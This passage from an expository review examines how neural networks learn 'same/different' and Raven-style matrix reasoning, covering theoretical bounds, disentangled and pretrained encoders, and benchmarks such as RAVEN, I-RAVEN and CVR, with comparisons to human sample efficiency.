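Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020), in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, proved a more general version. In their example, a learner is trained on two-letter words without Y or Z and has to accept words with two identical letters. Swapping Y and Z in the second position only turns YY into YZ but leaves the training words unchanged, because none of them contains either letter. If making this swap in both the training data and the test word never changes the learner's answer, the learner must rate YY and YZ equally. Fully connected networks trained by gradient descent from suitable random weights meet this condition when the letters'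 vectors have equal length and are at right angles to one another, as in one-hot codes. *Generalization Limits of Graph Neural Networks in Identity Effects Learning* (2023) extends the result to graph networks, which represent the letters as linked nodes.

Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, proved that fully connected networks of any depth fail to generalise "same" and "different" to unseen pairs, however long they are trained. If the correct outputs are +1 for "same" and −1 for "different", the expected squared error on at least one kind of unseen pair is 1 or more, which is no better than always outputting 0. They point out that some weights do solve the task, so the network can represent a solution but training does not find it.

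These proofs depend heavily on how the letters are encoded. Brugiapaglia and colleagues trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers on 24 matching words, AA to XX, and 48 non-matching ones, and repeated each experiment 40 times. With one-hot codes and with random codes at right angles to each other, the networks' ratings of new words did not reflect the rule. They then gave each letter a code that switched on three of 26 inputs, so that different letters could share inputs. The networks now rated YY and ZZ higher on average than YZ and ZY, though far from perfectly. Presumably, training had set some of the weights that Y and Z used, because familiar letters used them too.

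Drawings resemble these overlapping codes more than they resemble one-hot codes, since a new shape shares many pixels with familiar ones. So the proofs do not show that a network must fail on new pictures.

### What a shared encoder changes

An encoder is the part of a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called a vector. If the network uses the same encoder for both positions, object c becomes the same vector z_c on the left and on the right. The matching pair (c, c) becomes (z_c, z_c), while (c, d) becomes (z_c, z_d). If c never appeared in training, z_c may be little more than random numbers, but the two copies are still identical, so their difference is zero, as it is for every matching pair. If the later layers learn from five objects to answer "same" when the difference is zero, they will also be right about the other 95.

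The earlier argument fails because the network must now treat an object the same way in both positions. One can still swap the labels of c and d, but only in both positions at once. This turns (c, c) into (d, d), which has the same correct answer.

Sharing an encoder makes the rule much easier to express, but the later layers can still memorise the five training vectors. All the networks that Webb and colleagues compared had a shared encoder. Several generalised to new objects on some tasks when trained on enough other objects. One of these was a transformer, the design behind large language models, in which each part of the input can draw on every other part. In the most extreme conditions, only the network that Webb and colleagues had designed around comparison still generalised, scoring at least 95% even after training on two objects and four puzzles.

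### How many objects are enough?

Theory gives no single number, because the answer depends on how the network represents objects and how much that representation changes during training.

In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) studied a fully connected network with one hidden layer. Each object is a random vector of d numbers, and the network receives two such vectors side by side. This input is equivalent to one-hot codes passed through a fixed encoder that both positions share, so a plain network can succeed here despite the proofs above.

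They first wrote down a solution that needs only four hidden units. If s is the sum of the numbers in the left vector and t the sum in the right, the output is

f = |s + t| − ρ|s − t|,

where ρ is a positive weight, and a positive output means "same". When the objects match, s equals t, so the second term disappears and f = 2|s|. When they differ, f is negative with probability (2/π)·arctan ρ, which is 50% for ρ = 1 and 94% for ρ = 10. A network that puts enough weight on the difference is therefore nearly always right.

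Whether training finds something like this depends on what Tong and Pehlevan call richness, meaning how much the network's internal representations change during training. The hidden units of a rich network change to suit the task, while those of a lazy network barely move from their random starting weights, so it can use only the comparisons those weights happen to provide. Settings such as the learning rate and the scale of the output determine whether a network is rich or lazy.

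For a rich network trained on L objects, with L at least 3, Tong and Pehlevan estimate the accuracy on new objects as

½ + ½Φ(√(2(L² − L) / (13(π − 2)))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives about 91% for three objects, 97% for five and almost 100% for ten, regardless of d. The derivation is heuristic, although the formula agrees closely with their simulations. What they proved about rich learning is narrower. In a modified network with fixed output weights, and with unlimited objects and puzzles, the weights that best separate the two answers have the same structure as the four-unit solution.

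For lazy networks, they proved that the error is at most of order exp(−L/d²). The number of training objects therefore needs to grow no faster than d², so doubling the length of the vectors may require four times as many objects. The bound does not prove that lazy networks need that many, but the simulations were consistent with it. For a 32×32 image, d² would be about a million, but this figure is only suggestive because the bound contains an unknown constant and real images are not random vectors.

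Tong and Pehlevan also tested the idea on images. Richer networks needed fewer distinct training patterns to match random black-and-white blocks, and fewer distinct shapes to match figures made of five squares, even when one figure was rotated. The result was less clear for photographs, where the network had to decide whether two pictures belonged to the same category. Richness generally helped, but the richest network did worst, possibly because it overfitted the limited set of images.

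Boix-Adserà and colleagues' positive result concerns transformers. They consider tasks defined by templates, such as "αα" for "same" and "αβ" for "different", where any symbol can stand in for each Greek letter. They proved that a sufficiently wide transformer with one layer can learn any task of this type and apply it to symbols it has never seen. With high probability, its error is at most

C·√(log(1/δ)/n) + C·√(1/ρ),

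where n is the number of training puzzles, δ is the allowed probability of failure, C is a constant that depends on the task, and ρ (unrelated to the ρ above) measures the variety of the symbols. If L symbols are equally common, any given symbol appears in a fraction 2/L of the non-matching pairs, and ρ works out at L/2. The second term is then C·√(2/L). Extra puzzles do nothing to reduce it, and halving it takes four times as many symbols. Since the value of C is unknown, the bound does not say how many symbols are enough.

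The proof also gives some intuition for why the two designs differ. Boix-Adserà and colleagues analysed a transformer in which only the last layer is trained, so it answers by comparing a new puzzle with the training puzzles using a fixed measure of similarity. For a fully connected network, the corresponding measure counts the positions that hold the same symbol in both puzzles. AA has no such positions in common with either BB or BC, so it is equally similar to both, and the measure can't show that AA belongs with BB. The transformer's measure also accounts for which positions within a puzzle match each other, which distinguishes BB from BC.

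In experiments, ordinary transformers needed surprisingly many examples even for tasks with two templates. A small change that made matches within a puzzle easier to detect cut the number needed about tenfold. The experiments used as many symbols as training puzzles, so they cannot show whether having few symbols or having few puzzles mattered more.

The most recent of these theories asks what happens when a network has to learn a rule and memorise exceptions to it. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, published in May 2026, use ordered items instead of matching ones. The learner sees that item 1 beats item 2, item 2 beats item 3, and so on up to item 9, along with one exception, such as item 6 beating item 4. It then has to judge pairs it has not seen. Cheng and Lippl derived an exact formula for the output of a simple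 model that, like a lazy network, has fixed internal representations:

- for a new pair, f = r_j − r_k;
- for a training pair, f = m·y + (1 − m)(r_j − r_k).

Here r_j and r_k are the ranks that the model has learned for the two items, y is the correct answer (+1 or −1), and m is the share of the output that comes from memory. The share m equals α/(α + 1/c), where α measures how far the model represents a pair as an indivisible unit, and c is larger when training penalises large weights less. A model with α = 1 is a lookup table and cannot judge new pairs, while a model with α = 0 uses only ranks and cannot learn the exception. A typical network with one hidden layer has an α of about 0.15. With c = 10, m is then 0.6, so the output for a training pair is 60% memory and 40% rule. As c grows, m approaches 1 and the model fits every training pair perfectly, but it still judges new pairs by rank.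 We therefore cannot tell from a perfect training score whether a model has learned a rule.

The exception also distorts the ranks. For some values of α and c, the model wrongly places item 7 above item 3, although neither is part of the exception. Cheng and Lippl found similar mistakes when they fine-tuned small language models on invented sports results. With a strong enough penalty on weight changes, the models got the comparison between items 3 and 7 wrong more than half the time.

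This theory does not predict how many objects a network needs. Its test pairs are new combinations of items that all appeared in training, and an item that never appeared would have no learned rank.

| Network and objects | Distinct training objects needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, one-hot codes | no number is enough for unseen objects | proof |
| Fully connected, random vectors, rich | about five | heuristic estimate and simulations |
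| Fully connected, random vectors, lazy | at worst proportional to d² | proof, with simulations |
| Wide one-layer transformer | unknown; part of the error bound falls as 1/√L | proof |
| Fixed-representation model of ordered items | no prediction; all items appear in training | proof |

Webb and colleagues' results do not fit easily with the estimate of five. Most of their networks failed on new characters after training on five, even though a shared encoder gave them an input much like Tong and Pehlevan's. This may be because their encoders learned from the same few characters and kept only the features that distinguished those characters from one another, whereas Tong and Pehlevan's vectors were fixed and random. Their networks may also have trained in too lazy a regime. Both explanations are conjecture, as is the larger step from these two-object tasks to Raven-style matrices, where a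 network has to find several attributes in each panel before it can compare anything.

### Held-out rules and the geometry of representations

Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, used a puzzle closer to real matrices and held out rules instead of objects. In this simplified puzzle, the solver sees one row of three panels and chooses which of two other rows follows the same rule. There are 40 rules, each combining a relation with an attribute, such as "constant shape". They trained four networks to name a row's rule, using 35 of the rules, and then tested them on puzzles that used the other five. A network's answer was the row whose internal representation was closer to the sample row's.

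All four models did better than chance on the unseen rules. SCL did best, and it also did well on I-RAVEN. On a set of 130 puzzles, SCL got 26.8% wrong and a group of 25 people got 27.0% wrong. The rule pairs that were hard for SCL were mostly the ones on which people spent longest, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across 13 pairs. But SCL had trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled rows, so the similar error rates do not mean that it learns from as few examples as people do.

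The clearest sign that networks learn a relation separately for each attribute comes from arithmetic rules, in which one panel plus or minus another gives the third. All four networks recognised arithmetic rules from training much more reliably than logical ones. On unseen rules, however, three did worse on arithmetic than on logic, and SCL did about equally badly on both. The networks had learned arithmetic for the attributes they were trained on and had trouble applying it to others.

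To explain such differences, Shang and colleagues treat each rule as a cloud of points, one for every row that follows it. They predict the error from a signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, which depends mainly on three properties of the clouds:

- The signal is the squared distance between the centres of two clouds, divided by the average squared spread of the sample row's cloud.
- The dimensionality, D, is the number of directions in which a cloud spreads substantially. If Rᵢ is the spread in direction i, D = (ΣRᵢ²)² / ΣRᵢ⁴. Equal spread in ten directions gives D = 10, and spread in only one direction gives D = 1.
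- The overlap is the extent to which the clouds spread along the line between their centres, where variation is most likely to cause confusion.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) rises with the signal and with the dimensionality D, and falls with the overlap. For two clouds of equal size with no overlap, it is proportional to the signal times √D, so quadrupling D raises it as much as doubling the signal. The predicted error is the area in the tail of a normal distribution beyond the SNR, which is 50% at an SNR of 0, 16% at 1 and about 2% at 2. These predictions closely matched the measured errors of all four networks.

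Training increased the signal for unseen rules in every network, with an especially large increase in SCL. But SCL's dimensionality fell and its overlap rose, while the other three networks improved on both measures. Shang and colleagues attribute this to compression. As a network learns to separate the training rules, it squeezes its representations into the few directions that distinguish those rules, and unseen rules end up in the same narrow space. If so, training on fewer rules should leave fewer useful directions for new ones. This would be a geometric counterpart to memorising objects, but it remains a conjecture because the study used 35 training rules throughout.

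They also propose a training objective, SNRloss, that rewards balance between these properties, not only correct rule names. They report that it leads to adequate generalisation with more balanced geometry. This is some evidence that the measures are useful for training as well as diagnosis, but not that they solve the problem.

### Rebalancing RAVEN

If networks learn each pairing of rule and attribute separately, they should do worst on the pairings they see least. Yang, Sanyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Cognitively-Inspired Neural Architecture for Visual Abstract Reasoning*, noticed that RAVEN's pairings are very unevenly distributed. Rules that change the number or position of objects can occur only in the three layouts with a grid. The training set contains 15,187 instances of these rules, compared with 209,810 for all other pairings. Networks also usually score lowest on the grid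 layouts.

Yang and colleagues built a rebalanced version, AB-RAVEN, with the same total of 42,000 training puzzles. They raised each grid layout from 6,000 puzzles to 12,400 and cut each of the other four from 6,000 to 1,200. This more than doubled the instances of the rare pairings, to 33,490. They left the test set unchanged and trained their own network, CPCNet, on both versions. CPCNet judges each answer panel separately, so it could not use the majority vote that makes many RAVEN scores unreliable.

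| Test layout | Trained on RAVEN | Trained on AB-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| 2×2 grid | 96.7% | 99.2% |
| 3×3 grid | 86.1% | 95.0% |
| Grid inside an outer object | 95.9% | 99.0% |
| Average of the four other layouts | 99.95% | 99.7% |

The gap between the grid layouts and the others shrank from 7.1 percentage points to 2.0. Performance on the other layouts barely fell, even though they had a fifth as many training puzzles. RAVEN evidently includes far more puzzles with those layouts than this network needs.

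Yang and colleagues conclude that the imbalance between rules caused the weak scores. The experiment supports this less firmly than they suggest, because CPCNet was trained on twice as many grids as well as more of the rare pairings, and practice at finding objects in a grid could help with every rule. RS-CNN improved by a similar amount on 3×3 grids when its training data roughly doubled, presumably with no change in the mix of rules. People also did worst on 3×3 grids, even though they had not learned from an unbalanced training set.

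The result shows that how a fixed number of puzzles is distributed matters a good deal, at least for one network. To test the explanation, one could keep 6,000 puzzles in each grid layout and change only how often their rules involve number and position.

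## How much of the data goes into learning to see

A network that starts from random weights has to learn from a set of matrices both how to read attributes such as shape, size and shade from the pixels and how those attributes relate across panels. A person taking Raven's test can already tell a triangle from a square and grey from black, and only has to find the relation. Networks may do badly with few puzzles mainly because they need most of them to learn to recognize the attributes.

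A network learns little about what the panels contain from the correct answer to a puzzle. Picking one answer out of eight conveys at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the answers to the 658 puzzles in the smallest RAVEN subset supply fewer than 2,000 bits in total. Learning to see and learning the rules also depend on each other. A rule about shape predicts nothing until the network can recognise shapes fairly reliably, and the network can't use the correct answer to check whether it has recognised them until it uses shapes in roughly the right way.

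Researchers measure how much of the data goes into learning to see by separating it from the rest of the task. Some train an encoder on images alone, then train a second network to solve puzzles from the encoder's output. Others provide labels for the attributes, or skip the pixels and supply the true attribute values. If learning to see takes most of the data, a network with this kind of help should need far fewer puzzles.

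### Encoders that keep attributes apart

Suppose a panel shows one object with size s and shade g. An encoder could store these as (s, g) or as (s + g, s − g), which contain the same information. To check whether size stays constant along a row, a network given (s, g) can compare one number per panel, while a network given (s + g, s − g) first has to learn that size is half the sum of the two numbers. An encoding like (s, g), which keeps each attribute in its own few dimensions, is called a disentangled representation.

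Van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, tested whether such encodings reduce the number of training puzzles a network needs. They built two sets of matrices from existing image collections, one from dSprites (flat shapes) and one from 3dshapes (solid objects in coloured rooms). Each matrix has six answer panels, so random guessing is right 16.7% of the time. The only kind of rule is that one, two or three attributes stay constant along each row while the rest vary.

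They trained 360 encoders on single images, without puzzles or labels. Each encoder was half of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and learns to reconstruct the image from them. An added penalty encouraged the numbers to vary independently. The 360 encoders come from six versions of this penalty, six strengths, five random starts and two image collections. For each encoder, they then trained ten versions of WReN, the network from the original PGM study, which makes 3,600 reasoning networks.

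Van Steenkiste and colleagues used five measures to score how disentangled each encoder was, and compared the scores with WReN's accuracy at seven points in training, from 1,000 to 100,000 steps. For about the first 20,000 steps, networks with more disentangled encoders were more accurate. The two scores that correlated most strongly with accuracy test whether one can tell from the encodings which attribute a group of images shares. Scores that test whether a single dimension captures each attribute correlated fairly weakly with accuracy. By 100,000 steps, disentanglement no longer mattered much, and accuracy depended more on how faithfully the autoencoder redrew the images. WReN can apparently learn to use an awkward encoding if it trains on enough puzzles, but it cannot recover information the encoder has discarded.

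Van Steenkiste and colleagues' few-sample regime extends to 20,000 training steps of 32 newly generated puzzles each. That is 640,000 puzzles, about 15 times as many as in RAVEN's training set, and the earliest measurement comes after 32,000. The puzzles were drawn from more than 10¹⁴⁴ possible ones, so the networks never had to reuse a small set. The results show that disentangled encodings make learning faster, but not what would happen with a few hundred puzzles, where a network could memorise the answers.

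The two best-performing scores also resemble the puzzles, because they are based on identifying which attribute stays the same while the others vary, and every matrix in the study requires this too. The correlation might be weaker for rules such as progression or XOR.

A simpler comparison in the same study gives more direct evidence that learning to see takes a lot of training. When WReN had to learn from pixels, it did poorly on average even after 100,000 training steps, and some runs got stuck giving all six answers equal probability. When van Steenkiste and colleagues gave it the true attribute values instead, it did well after relatively few steps. The puzzles and the reasoning network were the same, so the difference must come from learning to see.

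In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), Locatello, Poole and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 3dshapes puzzles with another type of encoder. It learned from pairs of images that differed in some attributes, without labels identifying which. Encoders that could redraw these pairs accurately led to better puzzle accuracy, but again only early in training. This is at best a partial replication, because two of the researchers had also worked on the 2019 study and the team used the same puzzles and training procedure.

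### Is disentanglement the right explanation?

In *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*, Nai, Wen and colleagues (2024) dispute that attributes need their own dimensions. They trained 360 disentangling autoencoders and 360 encoders with BYOL, a general-purpose method that does not encourage disentanglement. BYOL makes two altered copies of an image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and trains the encoder to represent both copies similarly. For each of the 720 encoders, they trained five WReNs and five transformers on the same kinds of matrices that van Steenkiste and colleagues used. The table shows the average accuracy of the five networks for the best encoder of each type.

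| Puzzles | Reasoning network | Disentangling encoder | BYOL encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3dshapes | WReN | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| 3dshapes | transformer | 87.0% | 88.0% |
| dSprites | WReN | 68.7% | 72.2% |
| dSprites | transformer | 66.4% | 78.1% |

BYOL does better in all four rows, although its encoders were much less disentangled. On 3dshapes the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so the two types probably did about equally well there. The gap of nearly 12 points for the transformer on dSprites is less likely to be due to chance.

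Nai and colleagues found that informativeness was a better predictor of accuracy. They measured it by how accurately a linear model could read the attribute values from the encoding. In the example above, (s + g, s − g) is not disentangled, but it is as informative as (s, g) because a linear model can recover s and g exactly. Disentangled encoders also tend to be informative, which would explain the 2019 result. Among encoders with similar informativeness, disentanglement made little further difference.

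This undermines the case for giving each attribute its own dimensions, but not the broader idea that puzzles are easier to learn when the attributes are easy to read from the encoding. It is also compatible with *DAReN* (2021), whose network learns to disentangle attributes and to reason at the same time and does better than earlier networks at both, since training that improves disentanglement may well make the encoding more informative too.

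Sun, Pagnucco and Song (2024), in *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products*, deliberately mixed the attributes together. Their encoder uses a fixed vector r for each attribute, such as wall colour, and a learned vector f for each value, such as orange. It represents an image as approximately

z = f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + …,

where f⊗r is a table of every entry of f multiplied by every entry of r. Each number in z therefore contains a bit of every attribute. As long as no r is a combination of the others, there is a vector u₁ that gives 1 when multiplied with r₁ and 0 with every other r. Multiplying z by u₁ then recovers f₁ and removes everything else. The attributes share all their dimensions but remain easy to read.

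With this encoder trained on images for only 100 steps, Sun and colleagues' reasoning network reached 80.4% on puzzles with six answers, compared with 63.1% for the best of seven rival encoders. The 100 steps measure how quickly the encoder learned to see, not how many puzzles the reasoning network needed.

In a separate test, Sun and colleagues did limit the number of puzzles, to 500. Their encoder led to an accuracy of 36.0%. The best rival reached 27.7%, and five of the seven scored between 18% and 20%, barely better than guessing. The comparison with the best rival isn't quite fair, since Sun and colleagues trained their encoder on pairs of images labeled with the attribute that differed, and the two best rivals had no such labels.

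An accuracy of 36% is still very low for a network that no longer has to learn from pixels. Even after the 100 steps, Sun and colleagues could predict the attributes of 3dshapes images from the encoding with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect prediction, so reading the attributes was probably not the main obstacle with 500 puzzles.

### Twenty to a thousand puzzles per rule

Most of these experiments used hundreds of thousands of puzzles. CVR, the odd-one-out benchmark, is a better test of learning from few examples, because Zerroug and colleagues trained networks on 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 puzzles for each of its 103 rules.

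Nine of the rules are elementary and concern one property each: shape, position, size, colour, rotation, mirror reflection, number, whether one object is inside another, or whether two objects touch. The other 94 combine up to four of these. A combined rule might concern the relative positions of objects that the solver must identify by size. To make a puzzle, a program fixes the relevant properties in three images, changes them in the fourth and varies everything else at random.

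Zerroug and colleagues trained either a separate network for each rule or one network on all 103 rules. The shared network also received a code that identified the rule, because an image can be the odd one out by accident. If three images happen to contain red objects and the fourth a blue one, the fourth is the right answer under a colour rule but perhaps not under a size rule.

They summarised each network's results in a sample-efficiency score, a weighted average of its accuracy aₙ at each training size n:

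SES = Σ aₙwₙ / Σ wₙ, where wₙ = 1/(1 + log n).

With the natural logarithm, which reproduces the published scores, accuracy after 20 puzzles has a weight of 0.25 and accuracy after 1,000 has a weight of 0.13. The score therefore only slightly favours networks that learn early, since the smallest training size counts about twice as much as the largest. The score also depends on which training sizes the researchers chose.

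Zerroug and colleagues wanted to separate learning to see from learning the rules, so they pretrained some networks on a million unlabelled images. They used MoCo-v3, which, like BYOL, trains a network to represent altered copies of the same image similarly. The table shows the results for ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network.

| ResNet-50 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | SES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
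| From scratch, one rule | 28.0% | 31.1% | 32.5% | 34.0% | 38.7% | 44.8% | 33.7 |
| From scratch, all rules | 27.5% | 28.2% | 29.9% | 33.9% | 52.1% | 59.2% | 36.0 |
| Pretrained, one rule | 40.5% | 47.3% | 52.9% | 56.8% | 61.9% | 67.7% | 52.4 |
| Pretrained, all rules | 44.3% | 50.3% | 55.3% | 59.5% | 68.9% | 79.2% | 57.0 |

For networks that learn one rule at a time, pretraining adds 12.5 points with 20 puzzles and 22.9 points with 1,000. A pretrained network does better with 50 puzzles than one without pretraining does with 1,000, so pretraining helps at least as much as a 20-fold increase in puzzles.

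Pretraining reduces the data needed by a smaller factor when one network learns all the rules. A pretrained network then needs 200 puzzles per rule to match one trained from scratch on 1,000, a fivefold reduction. This makes sense if many of the puzzles go into learning to see, because what a shared network learns about shapes from one rule can help with the others. With 1,000 puzzles per rule, it trains on 103,000 puzzles in total, so joint training can partly replace pretraining. With 100 or fewer puzzles per rule, however, joint training from scratch is slightly worse than learning each rule separately.

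Replacing only the part of a network that processes images can also raise accuracy considerably. SCL, the small matrix-solving network that scores 95% on I-RAVEN, reached 46.2% on CVR after joint training on 1,000 puzzles per rule. When Zerroug and colleagues attached the same reasoning design to ResNet-18, a stronger image network, accuracy rose to 64.0%. SCL evidently struggled with CVR partly because its vision was weak, which had not been apparent on RAVEN's simple drawings.

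When trained on 20 puzzles for a single rule, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches, benefited even more from pretraining than ResNet-50 did. The transformer's accuracy rose from 28.6% to 46.7%. But it did worse when it learned all the rules together, with or without pretraining. Zerroug and colleagues suspect that the patches make it hard to recognise CVR's shapes, which are outlines with no texture.

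Some attributes were much harder for the networks to see than others. After joint training from scratch, the convolutional networks learned most rules about position, size, containment and contact, but mostly failed on shape, rotation and reflection. All the networks solved the elementary counting rule but had trouble when counting was part of a combined rule. Zerroug and colleagues think the networks may have counted by a shortcut, such as adding up the dark pixels, which stops working when the objects vary in size.

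### Using one rule to learn another

If networks learned rules as combinations of simpler ones, they could reuse the simpler rules and need fewer training puzzles. Zerroug and colleagues first trained networks on elementary rules until their accuracy stopped improving, and then on combinations of those rules. Most did better than networks trained from scratch, and convolutional networks gained the most.

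They also tested transfer in the opposite direction by taking networks that scored above 80% on a combined rule and testing them, without further training, on its elementary parts. Accuracy was lower on the parts than on the combination. Someone who can compare the positions of the largest objects should be able to compare sizes, so the networks probably solved the combined rules in some other way. But the changed layout of the images may also have lowered accuracy. Better vision could explain much of the transfer from simple rules to combinations, because a network that has learned to judge size can use the same visual features in a new rule without having a separate concept of size.

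### How people compare

Zerroug and colleagues tested 21 people on 45 of the rules, the nine elementary ones and 36 combinations. Each person tried six rules, with 20 puzzles for each. On the same 45 rules, the jointly trained networks scored as follows:

| Learner | 20 puzzles per rule | 1,000 puzzles per rule |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 from scratch | 28.0% | 57.9% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained | 45.7% | 78.3% |
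| People | 78.7% | not tested |

The pretrained ResNet-50 needed 1,000 puzzles per rule to match people, 50 times as many as they had. In total, the network trained on 103,000 puzzles, almost 860 times the 120 that each person had. The human average comes from only about three people per rule, but the gap is far too large for the small sample to explain.

The network also had the advantage of pretraining on a million images from CVR's own training set, which the puzzle count leaves out. That is enough images for 250,000 puzzles. If Zerroug and colleagues drew them evenly from all the rules, a network given 20 labelled puzzles per rule had already trained on unlabelled images from about 2,400 more puzzles per rule. The human participants had never seen these images, though they had a great deal of other visual experience.

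Pretraining may also have taught the network something about the relations. In a Raven-style matrix, the rule connects different panels, so an encoder that processes one panel at a time can't learn it. In CVR, many of the relations are within a single image, such as a match between two shapes. An encoder could learn to represent such a match without training on any puzzles. Some of the improvement that looks like better vision may therefore come from having learned part of the rule.

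After pretraining and joint training on 10,000 puzzles per rule, ResNet-50 reached 93.1% accuracy across all 103 rules. The network can evidently solve most of them, so its failures with small training sets come from not learning enough from so few puzzles.

### Learning to see from labelled panels

In *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues (2022) measured seeing separately from reasoning. Their system, NVSA, has a front end that learns to identify the objects in each panel and a reasoning component with the rules of RAVEN built in, so all the training goes into the front end.

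Labels that name the attributes provide much more information than correct answers. A RAVEN object has one of five shapes, six sizes and ten shades, or 300 combinations, so naming all three attributes provides up to 8.2 bits. In a puzzle with one object per panel, labels for all 16 panels provide up to about 130 bits, compared with 3 bits for the correct answer, although the rules make some labels predictable.

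With labels for all 42,000 training puzzles, the front end identified every attribute of every object in 99.8% of test panels. With labels for 6,000 puzzles, it did so in 97.2%. About two thirds of the loss came from 3×3 grids, where accuracy dropped from 98.6% to 86.2%, even though Hersche and colleagues had given that layout the largest share of the 6,000. Accuracy stayed above 96% on each of the other six layouts.

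Accuracy on single panels can be misleading, because a solver has to read many panels correctly to solve one puzzle. If mistakes were independent, a front end that is right on 97.2% of panels would read all eight context panels and the correct answer correctly only 77% of the time. On 3×3 grids it would do so 26% of the time. The effect on NVSA's answers should be smaller than this suggests, because its front end passes on probabilities for all possible values, and a value it rates as unlikely can still turn out to be right. The 6,000 puzzles contain 96,000 labelled panels, so the training set is small only when measured in puzzles.

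Hersche and colleagues also trained NVSA without attribute labels, using the correct answers and the names of the rules:

| NVSA's training | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers and rule names | 87.7% | 88.1% |
| Attribute labels | 98.5% | 99.0% |

Attribute labels remove about nine tenths of the error on both datasets. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since Hersche and colleagues trained a separate network for each layout when they had no attribute labels and a single network for all layouts when they did. But the reasoning half of the system was the same, and it scored between 96.9% and 99.6% on the three layouts with grids when given the true attributes. So for a system that already knows the rules, almost all the difficulty of RAVEN is in learning to see the attributes.

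A front end can also memorise the combinations of attribute values in its training data. When Hersche and colleagues left some combinations out of the training panels, the standard version could not recognise them, while a modified version identified up to 72%. A network can learn to recognise a white triangle and a black square but not a black triangle, so it may need examples of many combinations before its vision is reliable.

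### Pretraining on photographs

Pretraining can help even when the images are very different from the puzzles. Zhuo and Kankanhalli (2020), in *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Neural Networks*, trained four image-recognition networks of increasing depth on RAVEN. Some started from random weights, and others from weights already trained to classify photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection.

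| Starting point | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 77.2% | 54.3% | 70.6% | 52.0% |
| ImageNet weights | 76.4% | 75.9% | 86.3% | 85.8% |

Pretraining made almost no difference to the smallest network but added 16 to 34 points to the others. It also let ResNet-50 finish learning after 12 passes through the training set instead of 30.

Some of this improvement may come from ImageNet weights giving training a better starting point, rather than from better vision. Deep networks are hard to train from random weights, and the scores in the top row show no clear trend with depth. Good visual features should also help at any depth, but pretraining gave ResNet-18 no advantage.

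Because RAVEN's answer panels are flawed and Zhuo and Kankanhalli fed all 16 panels into the network together, the network could have taken a majority vote among the answers. That shortcut still requires the network to recognize the attributes, so the experiment provides some evidence about vision but little about rules. There is also direct evidence that their later network, DCNet, relied heavily on the shortcut. Hersche and colleagues list its accuracy as 93.6% on RAVEN but 49.4% on the repaired I-RAVEN.

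Pretraining is one way to reduce the data needed to learn to see, and changing how a network takes in an image is another. *Mind the GAP* (2024) reports better sample efficiency from networks that process an image as a series of glimpses instead of all at once.

### What remains once a network can see

CVR gives the best estimate of how much of the shortfall is perceptual. With 20 puzzles per rule, people score 50.7 points higher than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. Pretraining on a million images closes 17.7 points of that gap, or about 35%, and leaves 33 points.

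The true perceptual share could be larger than a third, because pretraining does not produce perfect vision and the features it learns may leave out details that matter for some rules. It could also be smaller, because pretraining on CVR's images may teach relations as well. We also cannot attribute the other two thirds entirely to people being better at learning rules from examples, because adults already know what "inside", "touching" and "the same shape" mean and only have to work out which of these ideas a puzzle uses.

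The result for NVSA looks very different, with attribute labels removing about 90% of its error, because NVSA starts with the rules and little except seeing can go wrong. WReN and ResNet-50 also have to learn the rules, and the evidence suggests that this still takes a lot of data. Even with an encoder that made attributes easy to read, Sun and colleagues reached only 36% accuracy after training on 500 puzzles.

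A more precise estimate would require training one reasoning network on the same small sets of puzzles three times, once with pixels, once with a pretrained encoder and once with the true attribute values. The errors that remained with the true values would show how much of the difficulty lies in learning the relations. Van Steenkiste and colleagues made almost this comparison, but with an unlimited supply of new puzzles. For small training sets, the results so far suggest that learning to see takes a substantial part of the data, and that networks without built-in rules would still need far more puzzles than people do, even if they were given the true attribute values.

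## Building comparison into the network

A network that can recognize shape, size and shade still has to learn which things to compare and what to look for when comparing them. Building comparison into the architecture leaves less to learn during training. Existing designs range from networks that only process panels in pairs to systems that start with a list of the possible rules.

### Comparing panels and rows

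WReN, the network from the original PGM study, builds in very little. It puts one answer panel a into the gap and uses the same encoder to turn each of the nine panels into a vector e, with a tag for the panel's position in the grid. It then scores the completed grid as

score(a) = f( Σ g(eᵢ, eⱼ) ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of panels, and f and g are small fully connected networks.

Van Steenkiste and colleagues point out that the network cannot easily overfit to individual panels because the same g handles every pair. Sharing g also lets it train on more pairs from each puzzle. A completed grid has 81 ordered pairs, counting each panel with itself, and 64 of them involve only the context panels. The other 17 change with each of the eight possible answers, so g processes 200 different pairs per puzzle.

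The pairwise comparison helps on PGM. *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (2020) lists WReN at 63% and Wild-ResNet, which also scores each answer separately but uses a standard image-recognition network instead of the pairwise comparison, at 48%. However, sharing g is not enough when puzzles are scarcer, since WReN reaches only 23.8% on I-RAVEN.

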